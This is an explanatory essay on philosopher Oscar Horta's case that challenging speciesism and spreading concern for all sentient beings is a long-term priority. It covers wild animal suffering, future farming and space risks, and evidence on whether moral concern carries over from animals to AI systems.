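# Oscar Horta's case for moral circle expansion as a long-term priority

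## Who is Oscar Horta, and how did his ideas reach effective altruism?

Oscar Horta is a Spanish moral philosopher, a professor at the University of Santiago de Compostela and a co-founder of Animal Ethics, a non-profit that argues for giving moral consideration to all sentient beings. This means that when we decide what to do, we should take into account the interests of every being that can have experiences that are good or bad for it. Horta's academic work deals mainly with discrimination against animals and the suffering of animals in the wild. He draws on this work to argue that spreading concern for all sentient beings now is a priority. Most of the beings our actions affect will live in the far future, he argues, and many of them may suffer because those in power do not care about them.

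Some of the argument's vocabulary comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better should be a priority. Strong longtermism holds that it should be the highest priority. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Moral circle expansion is an increase in the kinds of beings that people or institutions give moral consideration. The phrase is mainly associated with the Sentience Institute, a think tank that began work in 2017. Horta usually speaks of challenging speciesism instead, which reflects where he started.

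### Speciesism

Horta was an activist before he was an academic. He worked with Spanish animal rights organisations from the mid-1990s, and in 2007 he completed a doctorate at Santiago on speciesism as a problem for bioethics. His book *Un paso adelante en defensa de los animales* (2017) appeared in English in 2022 as *Making a Stand for Animals*. Its closing chapters are about wild animals and animals who do not exist yet.

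Horta's most cited paper, by his own account, is *What Is Speciesism?* (2010). Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and philosophers have disagreed since about how much it covers. Horta defines it as "unjustified disadvantageous consideration or treatment" of anyone who falls outside a given species or set of species. The definition is deliberately wide. On a narrower one, a person is speciesist only if species membership alone is the reason for the worse treatment, so someone who discounts pigs because they are less intelligent would not count. Horta grants that the argument for the narrow definition is sound, but thinks practical reasons outweigh it. Everyone would still call a Ku Klux Klan member racist if he looked down on other groups because he thought their culture less developed, and Horta sees no reason to hold the word "speciesism" to a stricter test. Speaking to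 the Sentience Institute in 2020, he called the stricter test a "meta-discrimination" because it takes one form of discrimination less seriously than another, even in defining it.

A person can be speciesist without harming animals. In an essay for Oxford Public Philosophy, Horta gives the example of a vegan who avoids hurting animals but donates only to help humans, on the principle that we should help our own species first. Anyone who would rescue humans from a flood or an epidemic but thinks animals in the same position are not our concern is also speciesist. Antispeciesism, as Horta uses the term, therefore applies well beyond farms and laboratories, to settings where humans do not use animals at all.

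Horta uses "unjustified" to mean that no sound justification exists, which makes speciesism wrong by definition. The philosopher François Jaquet objected to this in 2019. According to *New publication of F. Jaquet*, by the research group GREEA, he argues that on Horta's account people can no more debate whether speciesism is justified than whether murder is legal. Jaquet had raters classify philosophy papers from their titles and abstracts, and concluded that philosophers use the word "speciesism" descriptively. He thinks they should continue to do so because of its role in academic and public debate. He also compares it to "racism", a word the French journalist Gaston Méry apparently coined around 1892 for his own views.

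Horta had already answered part of this objection in 2010. He wrote that if human interests really do count for more, then believing so is not speciesist, and that two people can share his definition while disagreeing about what falls under it. His definition therefore leaves the dispute about animals open and makes it a question of whether a given preference for humans is justified. Anyone who prefers Jaquet's usage can read "unjustified speciesism" wherever Horta writes "speciesism" without changing the case about the future. Jaquet is not defending speciesism. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025), he answers three challenges to the view that speciesism is pervasive.

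### Sentience and moral status

Horta's substantive case against favouring humans rests largely on two arguments. The first, which he calls the argument from species overlap, concerns the attributes that people cite to set humans apart, such as complex thought, ties of sympathy or power. Each is absent in some humans, and infants lack several. Anyone who uses such an attribute as the criterion for moral consideration must therefore either exclude the humans who lack it or give up the criterion. The second is the argument from relevance. When we decide whom to consider morally, we are deciding whose interests to weigh when our acts could harm or benefit someone. Sentience makes a being capable of being harmed or benefited, so the relevant criterion is sentience, not intelligence or species.

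This criterion is not tied to a list of species. It includes vertebrates and many invertebrates but excludes sponges, which have no nervous system. Horta adds that it would include genetically engineered animals and artificial conscious entities if they come to exist, which extends the theory from animals such as pigs and shrimps to beings in the far future.

Horta (2017) argued that ethics should drop the concept of moral status. Philosophers usually use it to say that humans count for more than other sentient beings, a view an opponent could still hold after accepting all of the above. Horta thinks status is an arbitrary and irrelevant criterion if it just means having an interest in living or a capacity for well-being, and a trivial and confusing one if it is another word for moral consideration. The concept has real consequences when it lets equal interests count unequally, and Horta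 finds the implications of that use hard to believe. If humans rank higher because cognitive capacities are so valuable, then exercising those capacities should take priority over our own well-being, and few people live as if that were true. Full moral status also allows for what he calls status monsters, beings with capacities so far above ours that our interests would have to yield to theirs.

Suppose a crab is in intense pain and a pig is in mild pain. Horta's view is that we should help the crab first because its pain is worse, whereas someone who ranks pigs above crabs has a reason to help the pig first. His view allows that crabs and pigs may have different interests, and that a crab may not be able to suffer as much as a pig. If a pig has more at stake in some other case, the larger interest counts for more. But once we have accounted for the size of each interest, he rejects any further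 discount for being a crab.

This means Horta has to compare the strength of experiences across very different nervous systems, and in a crab's case to judge whether there are any experiences to compare. Talk of moral status partly hides this difficulty. Horta has given up the term, but most of the field still uses it. A footnote in a chapter of *Rethinking Moral Status* mentions his complaint, along with a similar one that Benjamin Sachs made in 2011. His position still matters for what he says about the future. If the beings who live then are small, strange or artificial, he would not rank them below us, but would count them according to what they can feel.

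### Wild animals, and who wrote about the future first

Horta is also known for his work on wild animal suffering, the harm that wild animals undergo from hunger, disease, weather, parasites, conflict and other causes. In a stable population, on average, only one offspring per parent reaches adulthood. Many species produce thousands or millions of eggs, so most of the animals that hatch die young, often painfully and before much good can happen to them. Horta calls the opposite view, that wild animals mostly live happy lives, the idyllic view of nature. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has credited Horta with getting him interested in the subject.

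In the first of two podcast episodes with the Sentience Institute, Horta conceded that it is speculative to infer the amount of suffering from the number of offspring, since nobody has access to the animals' mental states. He also said that his concern does not depend on the total amount of suffering. He is an egalitarian who cares especially about those who are worst off, so a minority of very bad lives would be enough to trouble him.

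Horta was not the first to make this argument. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a version of it in 1995, and later became less certain that suffering prevails. Brian Tomasik, an American who writes about reducing suffering, went further in his 2009 essay *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*. He advised activists to promote concern for wild animals among other activists and academics, mainly because future humans with advanced technology might spread wildlife to other planets or run simulations that contain sentient creatures, without giving much thought to what those creatures would feel. This is most of the argument Horta now defends. In 2011 Tomasik followed it with *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, on how colonising space could multiply suffering.

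Tomasik also helped found the Foundational Research Institute, which changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. The institute focused on large-scale future suffering, and in 2016 it published an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor arguing that reducing s-risks was a neglected priority. When the Sentience Institute asked Horta how his work differed from Tomasik's, he said that as a moral philosopher he had examined what different ethical theories imply about wild animals. He also said that he had worked more on strategy, while Tomasik had tended to ask what could be done under more ideal conditions.

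### The route into effective altruism

Horta put that strategy into practice through Animal Ethics. Some sources date its founding to 2012. Horta says it began work in 2013, in an interview with two Brazilian researchers (Horta, Morgado and Ludolf's *Oscar Horta*, 2026). The founders chose areas that mattered a great deal for animals but that other advocates neglected: speciesism, help for wild animals, invertebrates, and future animals. The organisation has since built a website in 15 languages and given several hundred talks and classes.

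In the second podcast episode, Sentience Institute's *Oscar Horta of the University of Santiago de Compostela* (2020), Horta explained the thinking behind it. Wild animal suffering was the founders' main motive, but they also wanted to show what advocacy centred on speciesism would look like. Such advocacy prioritises changing attitudes over changing behaviour. Horta would rather spread ideas that make a society more considerate towards unfamiliar forms of sentience in the long run than secure changes that spare some animals next year. In what he guessed were hundreds of talks, he had found that most listeners accepted the case against speciesism if he presented it first, and objected much more if he began with the case against using animals. This evidence is anecdotal, as he acknowledged, and covers only what audiences accepted during talks. He had not compared his framing with appeals to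 compassion or to moral consideration in general.

Effective altruists were by then debating animals and the far future largely without his input. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a post, *Human and animal interventions*, that gives reasons to think interventions for humans are more effective, according to the reading list in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Animal welfare*. One commenter replied that short-term human development was far from obviously a good guide to how the far future would go, and linked to the Foundational Research Institute.

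The post that brought animals and the far future together for newcomers appeared two years later, on 22 August 2016. In *Why animals matter for effective altruism*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jacy Reese (2016) made the case for animals using the movement's usual criteria of scale, neglectedness and tractability. Horta was among the fifteen people Reese thanked for feedback. Nearly all of the post concerned animals alive today. Only a short passage mentioned the much larger number of nonhuman beings who might exist later, including digital ones, though Reese called this the strongest factor for "many long-time EAs, including myself".

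A reader asked why the strongest reason got so little space. Another commenter answered that the overlap between animal ethics and the far future was "very controversial", even inside the movement, and that hostile journalists would quote it. As a compromise, this commenter suggested that introductory posts include a line saying such concerns belonged to research for the time being, perhaps with a link to the Foundational Research Institute. A third participant preferred openness even if it meant some loss of popularity. Reese replied that the near-term reasons were sincere too, and that a post mostly about the far future would have interested fewer of the people who had asked for one. The idea's arrival is therefore hard to date from what effective altruists published, because some of them already held it and chose to introduce it slowly.

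Reese later co-founded the Sentience Institute, and Horta has served on its advisory board. The institute presents moral circle expansion as a promising way to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering, a case it developed in its own terms. Horta's best-documented appearance before the movement in these years was a 2018 talk in London at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. He spoke about welfare biology rather than moral circle expansion. Welfare biology is a proposed field that would study what makes the lives of animals, especially wild ones, go well or badly. The two podcast episodes of 2020 were also mostly about wild animals.

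Horta and Animal Ethics have since explicitly linked their work to longtermism. On its page about the importance of the future, Animal Ethics urges advocates to spread concern about all sentient beings before new harms become imminent. It also funded a paper in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in which Gary O'Brien argues that longtermists must count all sentient beings. O'Brien also writes for Animal Ethics, so the paper is better evidence of the organisation's reach into academic journals than of independent agreement. In 2024 Horta and Mat Rozas published a paper on how badly the long-term future might go for sentient beings, and a documentary on AI and animals followed in 2026.

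After a lecture tour of China, Horta told the hosts of a vegan podcast, Q and Jojo (2025), in *【豆腐国际】Vol.01 Oscar Horta(西班牙道德哲学家)*, that most animal activists around the world do not know the debates about animals in the long term, though a growing number do. He counted these debates among the topics that nobody was discussing perhaps fifteen years earlier. That may be true of the animal movement as a whole, but Tomasik had already published his essay by then.

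## Why does Horta think the long-term future could go badly for sentient beings?

Horta gave his fullest answer in *Animals and Longtermism* (2024), a paper he wrote with Mat Rozas of Syracuse University. They start from two premises: we can influence the long-term future as well as the near future, and what happens in the long term is very important. Both premises are modest. Someone can accept the first while thinking we have only a little influence over the far future, and accept the second while thinking other things matter more.

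In a note, they go further and endorse strong longtermism. They believe that we should care equally about all future individuals and that vastly more individuals will live in the long-term future than live now. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on these views.

Nothing in longtermism restricts it to humans, although many writers define it as concern for the future of humanity. Horta and Rozas point out that people can want to shape the far future for different reasons, such as preserving human cultures, conserving biodiversity, or minimizing suffering. All of these people are longtermists because they give priority to the long term.

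So far, this point about the meaning of a word allows a longtermist to care about animals but doesn't require it. Horta and Rozas therefore also rely on the case for sentience as the criterion of moral consideration. They add that anyone who gives an animal's interests less weight than equal human interests still has to give them some weight. A longtermist who wants to ignore animals must therefore claim either that their interests count for nothing or that the far future will not be much better or worse for them whatever we do. Horta and Rozas spend most of the paper arguing that it could be much worse.

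The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and animals*, also argue that longtermists should count animals, because there are so many of them. By their figures, about a quadrillion aquatic vertebrates are alive today, which matches a low estimate of how many humans will ever live in the future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney had left animals out of his calculations, partly because he thought the effects on them were very unclear and partly because he doubted that including them would change his results by more than one or two orders of magnitude. Browning and Veit reject both reasons. Their conclusion depends on how much a fish's welfare counts relative to a human's, and they say longtermists should prioritize research on such comparisons.

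### Future suffering and uncertain odds

Horta's strong longtermism also requires that a harm count equally whenever it happens, which Animal Ethics calls temporal impartiality. Under this principle, preventing some suffering today is as important as preventing the same amount 50 years from now. Animal Ethics' *Why the long-term future is so important* (2025) argues that if it is unfair to care less about someone because they live far away, it is also unfair to care less because they will live later. Readers can test this by asking what they would want if they did not know when they would be born, or into which species.

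A critic can accept all this and still prefer to help animals now, because we know so little about the future. Animal Ethics responds with a choice between saving 3 animals for certain and having a high probability of saving 10,000, though we can't estimate that probability precisely. The second option still seems clearly better. We don't need a precise estimate to compare them, because the second option saves more animals on average whenever its probability is above 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

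The example is an easy case, though, because it assumes a high probability. The chance that a campaign today changes what happens in a thousand years could be well below 0.03%, and nobody knows how to measure it. If the campaign also has a probability q of backfiring and causing 10,000 animals to die, then p has to exceed q by 0.03 percentage points, and for the far future we may not know whether p or q is larger. Animal Ethics is right that we should not ignore an outcome because it is hard to assess. But temporal impartiality is only about how much future suffering matters, and we still need some reason to think that our efforts will reduce it.

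### More animals, and worse uses

Horta and Rozas begin their list of risks with humans' current use of animals. By the estimates they cite, humans kill more than 80 billion land-dwelling vertebrates and two trillion aquatic ones each year to use them as resources. For sentient invertebrates, the yearly figure may be as high as several tens of trillions. These totals could rise if the human population grows or if each person consumes more animal products. Both have happened in recent decades, even as the proportion of vegans increased. The totals could also rise if producers switch to smaller animals, and invertebrate farming is already growing.

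The total number of animals killed keeps rising even if the yearly number does not. If humans cut the killing to a tenth of its present rate and continued at that rate for a thousand years, they would kill a hundred times as many animals as they now kill in a year.

Each animal could also suffer more. Industrial methods have spread from land animals to fishes and then to invertebrates, and Horta and Rozas expect producers to find further methods nobody has yet imagined. Synthetic biology would also let them use modified or entirely new organisms. The "top-down" approach would alter the genomes of existing animals. The new animals might live with severe chronic pain, as some dogs and broiler chickens do now because of selective breeding. Engineers might instead try to reduce an animal's capacity for pain, but farmers could then use the animal in ways that caused other kinds of suffering, and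 if the modification failed, the animal might suffer badly without anyone noticing. The "bottom-up" approach would build organisms from inert components. Any that turned out to be sentient might be so unlike familiar animals that we would not recognise their suffering.

The growth in numbers and the genetic engineering of livestock are already under way, while sentient organisms built from scratch remain speculative. The same techniques could also improve animals' lives. Browning and Veit discuss breeding or engineering animals to feel more pleasure, and using gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, to improve welfare in the wild. So whether synthetic biology helps or harms animals depends a good deal on what the people who control it want.

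Horta and Rozas discuss digital minds only in a footnote. They think sentient beings that run on computers are less feasible than new animals made from existing ones, but perhaps more feasible than organisms built from scratch. They say the arguments for considering sentient beings would also apply to digital minds. How many digital minds there might be, and whether concern for animals would help them, are separate questions.

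### Wild animals on a warmer Earth and beyond it

The other main risk is that humans will increase wild animal suffering without meaning to. Horta and Rozas expect climate change to have mixed effects in the short term, since new conditions will harm some animals and help others. They worry more about the long term, when the coldest regions warm and animals move into some of the largest land masses on Earth. The number of land animals will then probably rise. The number of ocean animals will probably fall, because cold water supports more life, but the increase on land may be larger. The total number of animals can rise even if some species are lost. The animals best at colonising new areas have many offspring, and Horta thinks such animals tend to have the worst lives.

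The climate is certainly warming, but the net effect on the number of sentient animals is much less clear. In a 2020 Sentience Institute interview with Horta, the interviewer mentioned Brian Tomasik's estimate that human activity had on balance reduced both vertebrate and invertebrate populations over the previous 40 years. Horta and Rozas do not try to estimate the combined effect of warming and the loss of habitat to cities and farmland.

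Their most speculative scenarios involve life spreading into space. In 2019 an Israeli lander carrying tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions, crashed on the Moon. Any that survived could not have thrived there. Scientists have also discussed terraforming, which means engineering a planet such as Mars to support ecosystems like Earth's, and directed panspermia, the deliberate sending of life to other planets. Microbes already leave Earth with every mission, since nobody can sterilise a spacecraft completely. If some of them took hold elsewhere, their descendants might one day become sentient, and scarcity and natural selection would shape their lives as they do on Earth. These later steps are guesses, but the number of animals affected could be enormous.

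### Does suffering prevail in nature?

How bad it would be to spread wildlife depends on what wild animals' lives are like. Horta relies on his argument that most of them die young because their parents have far more offspring than can survive. In a stable population, an average of two offspring per pair survive to adulthood, so a pair that has four young loses two, and a pair that has 10,000 loses 9,998.

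Horta (2010), in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, estimated how much young Atlantic cod suffer in the Gulf of Maine. He assumed a million adults and two million eggs for each, or two trillion eggs in total. He also assumed that each egg has a one in ten chance of becoming a young fish, that each young fish has a one in ten chance of being sentient, and that the sentient ones suffer for ten seconds before they die. This comes to 200 billion seconds, or more than 6,300 years, of suffering each time the cod reproduce. Only females lay eggs, so about 3,200 years would be a better figure.

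Horta chose these assumptions to be very conservative, and the total is still large. But he used the example to defend the claim that suffering outweighs happiness in nature, so he needed to count the adults too. A million adult cod live a million fish-years between yearly spawnings. If they enjoyed one per cent of that time and felt nothing in the rest, they would have 10,000 years of enjoyment, about three times the suffering of the young if both are equally intense. Less cautious assumptions reverse the answer. If every young fish is sentient and takes ten minutes to die, they suffer for about 1.9 million years in total, which would outweigh the adults' enjoyment even if the adults enjoyed every moment. The result depends on how early young fish become sentient and on how long and how intensely they suffer, which nobody knows.

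Yew-Kwang Ng had also used a mathematical model in 1995 to argue that suffering prevails. In Groff and Ng's *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), he and Zach Groff corrected an error in it. The model treats enjoyment and suffering as rewards and punishments that steer animals towards reproducing. Both are costly for the animal to produce, and each extra unit of cost yields less additional feeling. Suppose that n animals fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds. Natural selection then maximises

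E(C_E) + S(C_S), subject to (C_E + nC_S) / (n + 1) = M,

where C_E is the cost spent on enjoyment in an animal that succeeds, C_S is the cost spent on suffering in an animal that fails, E and S are the amounts of feeling these costs produce, and M is the average cost available per animal.

When failure is common, suffering takes up more of the available resources, so natural selection favours less suffering per animal. But more animals suffer, so total suffering can rise or fall. Ng had concluded that suffering must exceed enjoyment if the curves for both flatten out as the resources used increase. In the corrected model, this conclusion also requires the squares of the curves to flatten out, and there is no obvious reason to expect that they do.

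Groff and Ng illustrate this with a logarithmic curve, ln(αC + 1), where α sets how much feeling a given cost produces. Suppose that 99 young fail for each one that succeeds. If α × M, which nobody has measured, equals 1, their formulas give more than four times as much total enjoyment as suffering. If it equals 2, they give about eight times as much suffering as enjoyment.

The correction removes one argument that suffering prevails, without showing that enjoyment does. Groff, in a talk also called *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, said that the correction does not directly challenge the simpler argument from early deaths. Some effective altruists have nevertheless taken it as grounds for optimism, reasoning that evolution reduces suffering that an animal can hardly avoid. Lukas Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, finds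 this plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little use for uninjured limbs, but not for sea turtles. Most hatchlings die, but the survivors may need their limbs for 50 to 80 years, so evolution cannot delay pain until the dangerous stage is over. Hunger does not fit the theory either, because an animal that stopped feeling it would stop looking for food. Gloor thinks we can learn little from such models in either direction. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive wild animal welfare*, set out to partly debunk the "hellish" view of nature, as Horta had done with the idyllic view. They concluded that without better ways of measuring welfare, both sides can only appeal to intuitions.

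Horta thinks Groff and Ng are wrong to treat pleasure and suffering as equally easy to produce, since in our own lives suffering comes much more easily. But he said in a Sentience Institute interview that the case for working on wild animal welfare doesn't depend on suffering outweighing happiness. A utilitarian who thinks nature contains more happiness than suffering still has a reason to reduce the suffering, as we do with humans whose lives are good overall. As an egalitarian, Horta would be troubled by the many terrible lives whatever the overall balance.

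This is a good reason to help wild animals who already exist, but it is less decisive about whether to spread wildlife to new places. Horta accepted in 2010 that if happiness outweighed suffering in nature, some utilitarians would have a reason to defend conserving it, even at the expense of the animals who suffer there. By the same reasoning, they might welcome wildlife on Mars. Horta could still object on egalitarian grounds, but he would have fewer allies. Gloor gives these utilitarians a different reason to agree with Horta: even someone who thinks wild animals are mostly happy could find better uses for a planet than filling it with ecosystems like ours.

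### Three conditions for large-scale suffering

Animal Ethics looks for what the different risks have in common. According to Animal Ethics, large amounts of suffering become likely when three conditions hold together:

1. A new technology could badly harm a large group of beings.
2. The people who control it have an interest in using it.
3. Those people do not care what happens to the beings it would harm.

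Factory farming met all three conditions. Cheap confinement systems became available, producers could profit from them, and neither producers nor most of their customers gave much weight to the animals' suffering.

Horta works on attitudes because of the third condition. Nobody can campaign against a technology that no one has thought of, and harmful technologies often have uses that people will not give up. The prospect of profit is also hard to remove. But if those in control cared about sentient beings in general, they would have a reason to reject or change a harmful technology, whatever it turned out to be. Animal Ethics contrasts this with narrower successes, such as a research method that makes one kind of animal experiment unnecessary. It expects efforts to change attitudes broadly to be more likely to succeed, but to have less concrete effects. Horta had reached a similar view about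 wild animals by 2010, when he argued that activists should mainly promote debate, fund research and challenge speciesism, since nobody could yet solve the main causes of suffering in nature.

However, concern has to be strong enough to outweigh the interest in using the technology. Many people dislike factory farming and still buy its products. The conditions also leave out malevolence, since Horta and Rozas deal with harm that comes from disregard. Learning that their victims are sentient would not stop people who want others to suffer. The conditions don't fit a warming climate neatly either, because warming would increase wild animal suffering as a side effect and no single group controls the warming. Indifference matters there mainly because it keeps people from looking for ways to help.

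### Will progress solve the problem anyway?

An optimist could accept everything so far and still think Horta's work is unnecessary. Future people may have no use for farmed animals once technology provides better alternatives, and moral progress may lead them to help other sentient beings of their own accord. On this view, whatever is best for humanity will also be best for animals.

Animal Ethics grants that cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, could greatly reduce the number of mammals, birds and perhaps fishes on farms. But it thinks substitutes for small crustaceans and insects are less likely, and these animals could outnumber all those that cultivated meat spared. Horta and Rozas add that a technology can greatly benefit humans while doing great harm to animals. Even people who no longer wanted to use animals might spread wildlife through space without thinking about it, or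 spend resources on themselves that could have prevented far more harm to others.

They reply that moral progress is uncertain and depends on people promoting concern for animals. Citing future progress as a reason not to promote that concern would be "self-defeating", because the progress would then be less likely.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that nobody needs to do this work, but it does not show that the next person or donation should go to it. Other advocates may already be doing enough to bring the change about, in which case more work would only make it come sooner. That could still matter a great deal, because at the present rate, ending the use of land vertebrates one year earlier would spare over 80 billion of them. But a strong longtermist would consider a one-year gain much less important than a lasting change in direction. To show that his work should come first,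 Horta would need evidence that it can prevent an indifferent future that would otherwise last, and that it does so better than the alternatives. One alternative is to improve human institutions first, so that later generations can better help animals. Browning and Veit take this possibility seriously and do not decide which should come first.

In the 2020 interview, Horta made a more modest case for funding. Suppose there is only a 5% chance of large-scale wild animal suffering in the far future, and work on it adds another 2 or 3% through its benefits for artificial beings. The field should then receive support in proportion to those figures, he said, and it receives far less. Someone could accept this argument for more spending and still give most of their money to another cause. *Why I No Longer Prioritize Wild Animal Welfare*, a post from within effective altruism, comes close to this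 position. It holds that some work on animals and the long term may be worthwhile but should not become a major focus of the movement.

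## Would widening moral concern now help beings in the far future?

Even if the future could go very badly for sentient beings, spreading concern now helps them only if advocates can change attitudes, the changes last, and concern for animals carries over to other kinds of beings. The last condition matters most if few of the beings in the far future are animals.

Jamie Harris raised this problem when interviewing Horta for the Sentience Institute in 2020. Harris expected wild animals to keep declining on Earth, and thought that people who settled other planets would probably take few with them. Most future beings would then be artificial or descended from humans. Horta replied that humans are unlikely to last, and that nonhuman animals are more likely to survive into the far future. But he agreed that artificial beings will probably outnumber biological ones.

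He still thought work for wild animals was worthwhile because concern for one group of beings raises concern for another, an effect he called spillover. People who learn to care about animals very unlike themselves may be readier to care about new forms of sentience. The public can also already connect with animal activism. And because nobody is to blame for most suffering in nature, anyone who wants to relieve it has to drop the idea that we need only care about harm we caused. Dropping that idea might help artificial beings who suffer by accident.

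### Does funding in proportion to probability follow?

Horta's example of funding in proportion to probability used 5% for wild animal suffering itself and 2 or 3% for spillover, though he said his own figures would probably be higher. The rule is correct under one condition. Suppose that doubling a field's budget always prevents the same further share of the suffering at stake, whatever the field. The best division of a fixed budget then maximises

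w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …,

where x is the money each field receives and w is the probability of its problem multiplied by the amount of suffering involved. The solution gives each field a share of the budget in proportion to its w. If the amounts of suffering are equal, the shares follow the probabilities, as Horta said.

But if artificial beings will be far more numerous, the amounts are probably not equal. To use invented numbers, suppose that wild animal suffering has a 5% chance of occurring in the far future, and that artificial suffering has a 50% chance and would be a thousand times as great. Suppose also that a programme for wild animals would prevent 1% of wild animal suffering and, through spillover, 0.001% of artificial suffering. Even with such weak spillover, the programme would do ten times as much expected good for artificial beings as for wild animals. A programme aimed directly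 at artificial beings would do more expected good overall if it prevented more than 0.0011% of their suffering. So the case for starting with animals depends almost entirely on how strong spillover is compared with direct work. At the end of the exchange, Harris also expressed uncertainty about this.

### The evidence from history and psychology

Horta's allies have argued for spillover at greater length than he has. The fullest case is *Moral circle expansion* (2021), by Sentience Institute co-founder Jacy Reese Anthis, who earlier wrote as Jacy Reese, and moral philosopher Eze Paez. On their definition, a community's moral circle has expanded since some earlier time if it now gives more consideration to entities that it then gave less than full consideration. People can therefore agree that an expansion has happened and still think it was a mistake. The definition also counts gains without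 subtracting losses, so a society that stopped caring about 1,000 individuals and started caring about 200 others would have expanded its circle.

Anthis and Paez divide the process into two steps. Concern for a group leads people to treat it better, and this progress makes later progress easier. They find the first step fairly obvious. For the second, they point to reformers who were ahead of their time. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued for the abolition of slavery, women's equality and better treatment of animals. William Wilberforce and George Thorndike Angell opposed slavery and helped found animal protection societies.

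These hand-picked cases show only that one person can hold both concerns. A sympathetic temperament could have produced both. Anthis and Paez address a different rival explanation, that growing wealth drove moral change, by pointing out that the British slave trade was still highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it in 1807. That is good evidence that moral concern can override an economic interest, but it does not show that abolition made anyone kinder to animals.

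The psychological evidence that Anthis and Paez cite is mostly correlational. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism. People who scored high on it also tended to score high on racism, sexism and homophobia, and on social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups. The scores were stable over four weeks, and they predicted what people ate and whether they gave money or time to help animals. Other studies that Anthis and Paez cite link belief in a sharp divide between humans and animals to racial prejudice in both children and adults.

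The correlation between speciesism and racism could arise because concern for one group spreads to others, but a common cause would also produce it. If a preference for hierarchy makes some people both racist and speciesist, persuading them to care about pigs may not change how they see other groups. The stability of speciesism scores helps Horta's case by suggesting that speciesism is a real attitude rather than a passing mood, but such attitudes may be hard to change.

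### From animals to AI systems

Horta's case requires moral concern to extend to beings much stranger than pigs, and newer research on this is not encouraging. The most direct evidence comes from *Substratism*, in which Ladak, Pauketat, Anthis and colleagues (2026) measured how far people devalue AI systems because they are not biological. Across five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants, this bias was weakly correlated or uncorrelated with other prejudices. The correlations should have been stronger if all prejudices had the same source.

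Some participants had to imagine exact digital copies of humans and pigs, with the same capacity for pain as the originals. According to a summary by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, reproduced by O'Toole (2026) in *Word*, they preferred to protect one biological pig over 1,000 digital pigs. The choice was hypothetical, and some people may not have believed that a digital pig could feel anything. Still, it is hard to think of a being to which concern for pigs should extend more easily than an exact copy of a pig.

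An earlier survey, *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, found that the best predictors of caring about AI systems were low substratism, being a science fiction fan, seeing technology as having a spirit of its own, and feeling positive emotions towards AI. Concern for animals was not among them. People currently give AI systems less moral consideration than almost anything else, including animals and the environment, according to the review in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025).

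There is some evidence that moral concern spills over from animals to machines. In *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, Manoli and Pauketat (2023) describe a study in which children aged five and seven who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. This is again a correlation, and families that keep dogs may differ in other ways. A robot dog also resembles a real one, and Manoli and Pauketat found little evidence that concern reaches beings with few familiar features, such as a language model without a body. They also warn that people often don't act on good intentions. In research on the environment, doing one green thing makes people intend to do others, but they don't necessarily follow through.

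Beliefs about sentience seem to matter more than general kindness. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave an entity was most strongly related to how sentient they thought it was. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) found in experiments with 2,702 participants that describing an AI as sentient raised the moral consideration people gave it.

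The experiments raised concern for AI without mentioning animals, which seems to favour direct work. However, *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) points out that people might see an AI as sentient and still give it little weight, as many do with animals. Horta's arguments address this failure. Someone who already believes that a machine can suffer may still need persuading that suffering is reason enough to care, and the case against speciesism could persuade them. This mechanism is plausible but narrower than general spillover. It would depend on people accepting a principle, so a campaign that only made them fonder of pigs might not have this effect.

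### Can attitudes change, and will they stay changed?

Speciesism is probably partly learned. *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) notes that children place more moral value on animals than adults do. O'Brien (2024) cites studies in which speciesist attitudes emerge between the ages of 11 and 18, and suggests that schools could teach children differently. However, if every generation learns speciesism while growing up, the effect of a campaign that persuades only adults will fade as those adults die.

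People's stated attitudes can also differ greatly from their behaviour. About 87% of American adults agree that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet the share who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 or 6% since 1999. Anthis and Paez therefore distinguish the moral circle people report from the one their choices imply. They think that in some societies the reported circle has been expanding for animals, while the implied circle has clearly narrowed because farms now confine so many of them.

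This makes "the moral circle" a vague target. An advocate could widen the circle people report in surveys while narrowing the one they act on, or extend it to dogs but not insects. Anthis and Paez accept that concern varies along several dimensions, such as physical distance, social distance and similarity to oneself, and progress along one need not bring progress along another. This objection applies less to Horta's own wording, because antispeciesism is a definite claim about which reasons count. It rules out caring about dogs but not about insects if both can suffer, though it is also much harder to get people to accept.

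The moral circle has not widened steadily. Some societies care less than they used to about dead ancestors, supernatural beings and the natural environment. Some ancient Roman philosophers included all animals when they discussed natural rights, but later philosophers left them out. Anthis and Paez don't think further expansion is inevitable. They think societies are unlikely to exclude women or people of colour again, because they expect forces such as commerce and cosmopolitanism to continue. They worry more that the circle will stop growing before it includes every sentient being.

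If progress is not guaranteed, advocates have more to do, but their gains are also less secure. Suppose the effect of a campaign on attitudes halves every 50 years. After 500 years, less than a thousandth remains, and the total effect over all time equals about 72 years at full strength, which a strong longtermist would consider negligible. If society's values instead became fixed 50 years from today, half of the effect would be permanent. This is why people who make Horta's case so often mention value lock-in, a state in which the values that guide a society become very hard to change. Without something like lock-in, or attitudes that each generation passes on to the next, it is difficult to see how a campaign today could matter in a thousand years.

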